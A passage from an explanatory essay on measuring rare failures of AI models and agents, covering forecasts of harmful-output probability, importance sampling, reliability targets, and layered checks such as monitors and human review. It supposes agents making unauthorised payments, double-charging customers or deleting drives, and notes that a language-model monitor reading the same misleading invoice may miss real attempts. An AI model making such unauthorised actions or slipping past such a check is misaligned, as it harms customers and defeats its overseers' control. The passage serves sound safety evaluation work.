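The trend is a straight line on a suitable scale. If q is a query's probability of producing the output, its score is −ln(−ln q). For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third each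 time:

| Most dangerous query in | Probability of the harmful output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment, the average error was a factor of about 20.

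The models date from 2024, and the tests covered single outputs and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific sentence from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. An agent's failure probability can't be calculated this way and has to be estimated from repeated runs. Measuring it on 1,000 tasks with 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs, more than three times the number needed to show directly that the failure rate is below 0.01%. Even then, a task with a failure probability of 0.01% would have a 99% chance of producing no failures in its 100 runs.

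### Obstacles with real agents

Splitting requires the assessor to restore the environment exactly as it was at each saved state. This is feasible when the agent works inside a container, and it saves money because the early steps don't have to be repeated. It is much harder when the agent uses live websites or other companies' services, because some actions, such as emailing a real supplier, can't be undone.

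Importance sampling requires the probability of each output under both the original model and the proposal. The provider of a closed model may return only text, in which case the assessor can't calculate the weights. They can still use importance sampling on anything whose frequency they control. Suppose logs show that the payment system fails during one request in 10,000, and the agent double-charges the customer in 20% of those cases. Direct testing would find an average of one such failure in 50,000 runs. An assessor who forces the payment system to fail in 500 runs will see about 100 double charges, and can multiply 20% by 1/10,000 to get 0.002%. This is probably the most practical rare-event method for agents today. Its accuracy depends on the logs, and it covers only the causes that the assessor thought to force.

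None of these methods can reveal failures under conditions the tests leave out, however many runs succeed. Attackers make this worse. Zhao notes that they can choose inputs in response to a system's defences, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future risk.

### The demand for several nines

Rabanser and colleagues ask for success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% in high-stakes work. Over a million runs a year, the lower rate would allow 1,000 failures and the higher rate 10. The range is a judgement, and it would reasonably differ between an agent that might issue a wrong refund and one that might delete a drive.

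Direct testing can support a claim of 99.9% reliability if a company can prepare and grade 2,995 fresh tasks and the agent really is that good. A claim of 99.999% requires about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is practical only if a program can create and grade the tasks. The specialised methods can't yet replace testing at that scale. Their best results come from short texts and small models, and an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten supports a claim of "below 0.001%" only if the estimate itself is below 0.0001%.

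However, the agent may not have to meet the requirement alone. Suppose it attempts an unauthorised payment in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and a separate check misses fewer than 1% of those attempts. Fewer than 0.001% of runs then end in an unauthorised payment. To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the assessor can test each at 97.5% confidence. That takes 3,688 agent runs with no unauthorised attempt and 368 planted attempts that the check catches every time, a total of 4,056 tests instead of 299,572.

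The planted attempts must be as hard to catch as the agent's real ones. If the check is another language model that reads the same misleading invoice, it may miss half of the real attempts, and the rate of unauthorised payments could then be close to 0.05%. This is a form of Butler and Finelli's objection to voting. The objection applies much less to a fixed rule, such as a program that rejects every payment above $100, because the rule doesn't depend on how convincing the invoice is.

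Human review can serve the same purpose. Rabanser and colleagues would give a reliability "discount" to tools whose output someone reviews, letting them meet a lower standard than unattended tools. The size of the discount also needs evidence. Zhao describes a study in which people missed some of the errors in language models' answers, especially on difficult questions.

Monitoring an agent in use can provide evidence from more runs than a test budget would cover. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day completes 29,956 in three days, and if none fails, the company can claim a failure rate below 0.01% for that period's mix of requests. Any failures affect customers, so monitoring suits mistakes that the company can detect and reverse. The company could start with 100 requests a day. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the first month would produce about three failures, enough to show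 that the agent had missed the target before most customers had used it.
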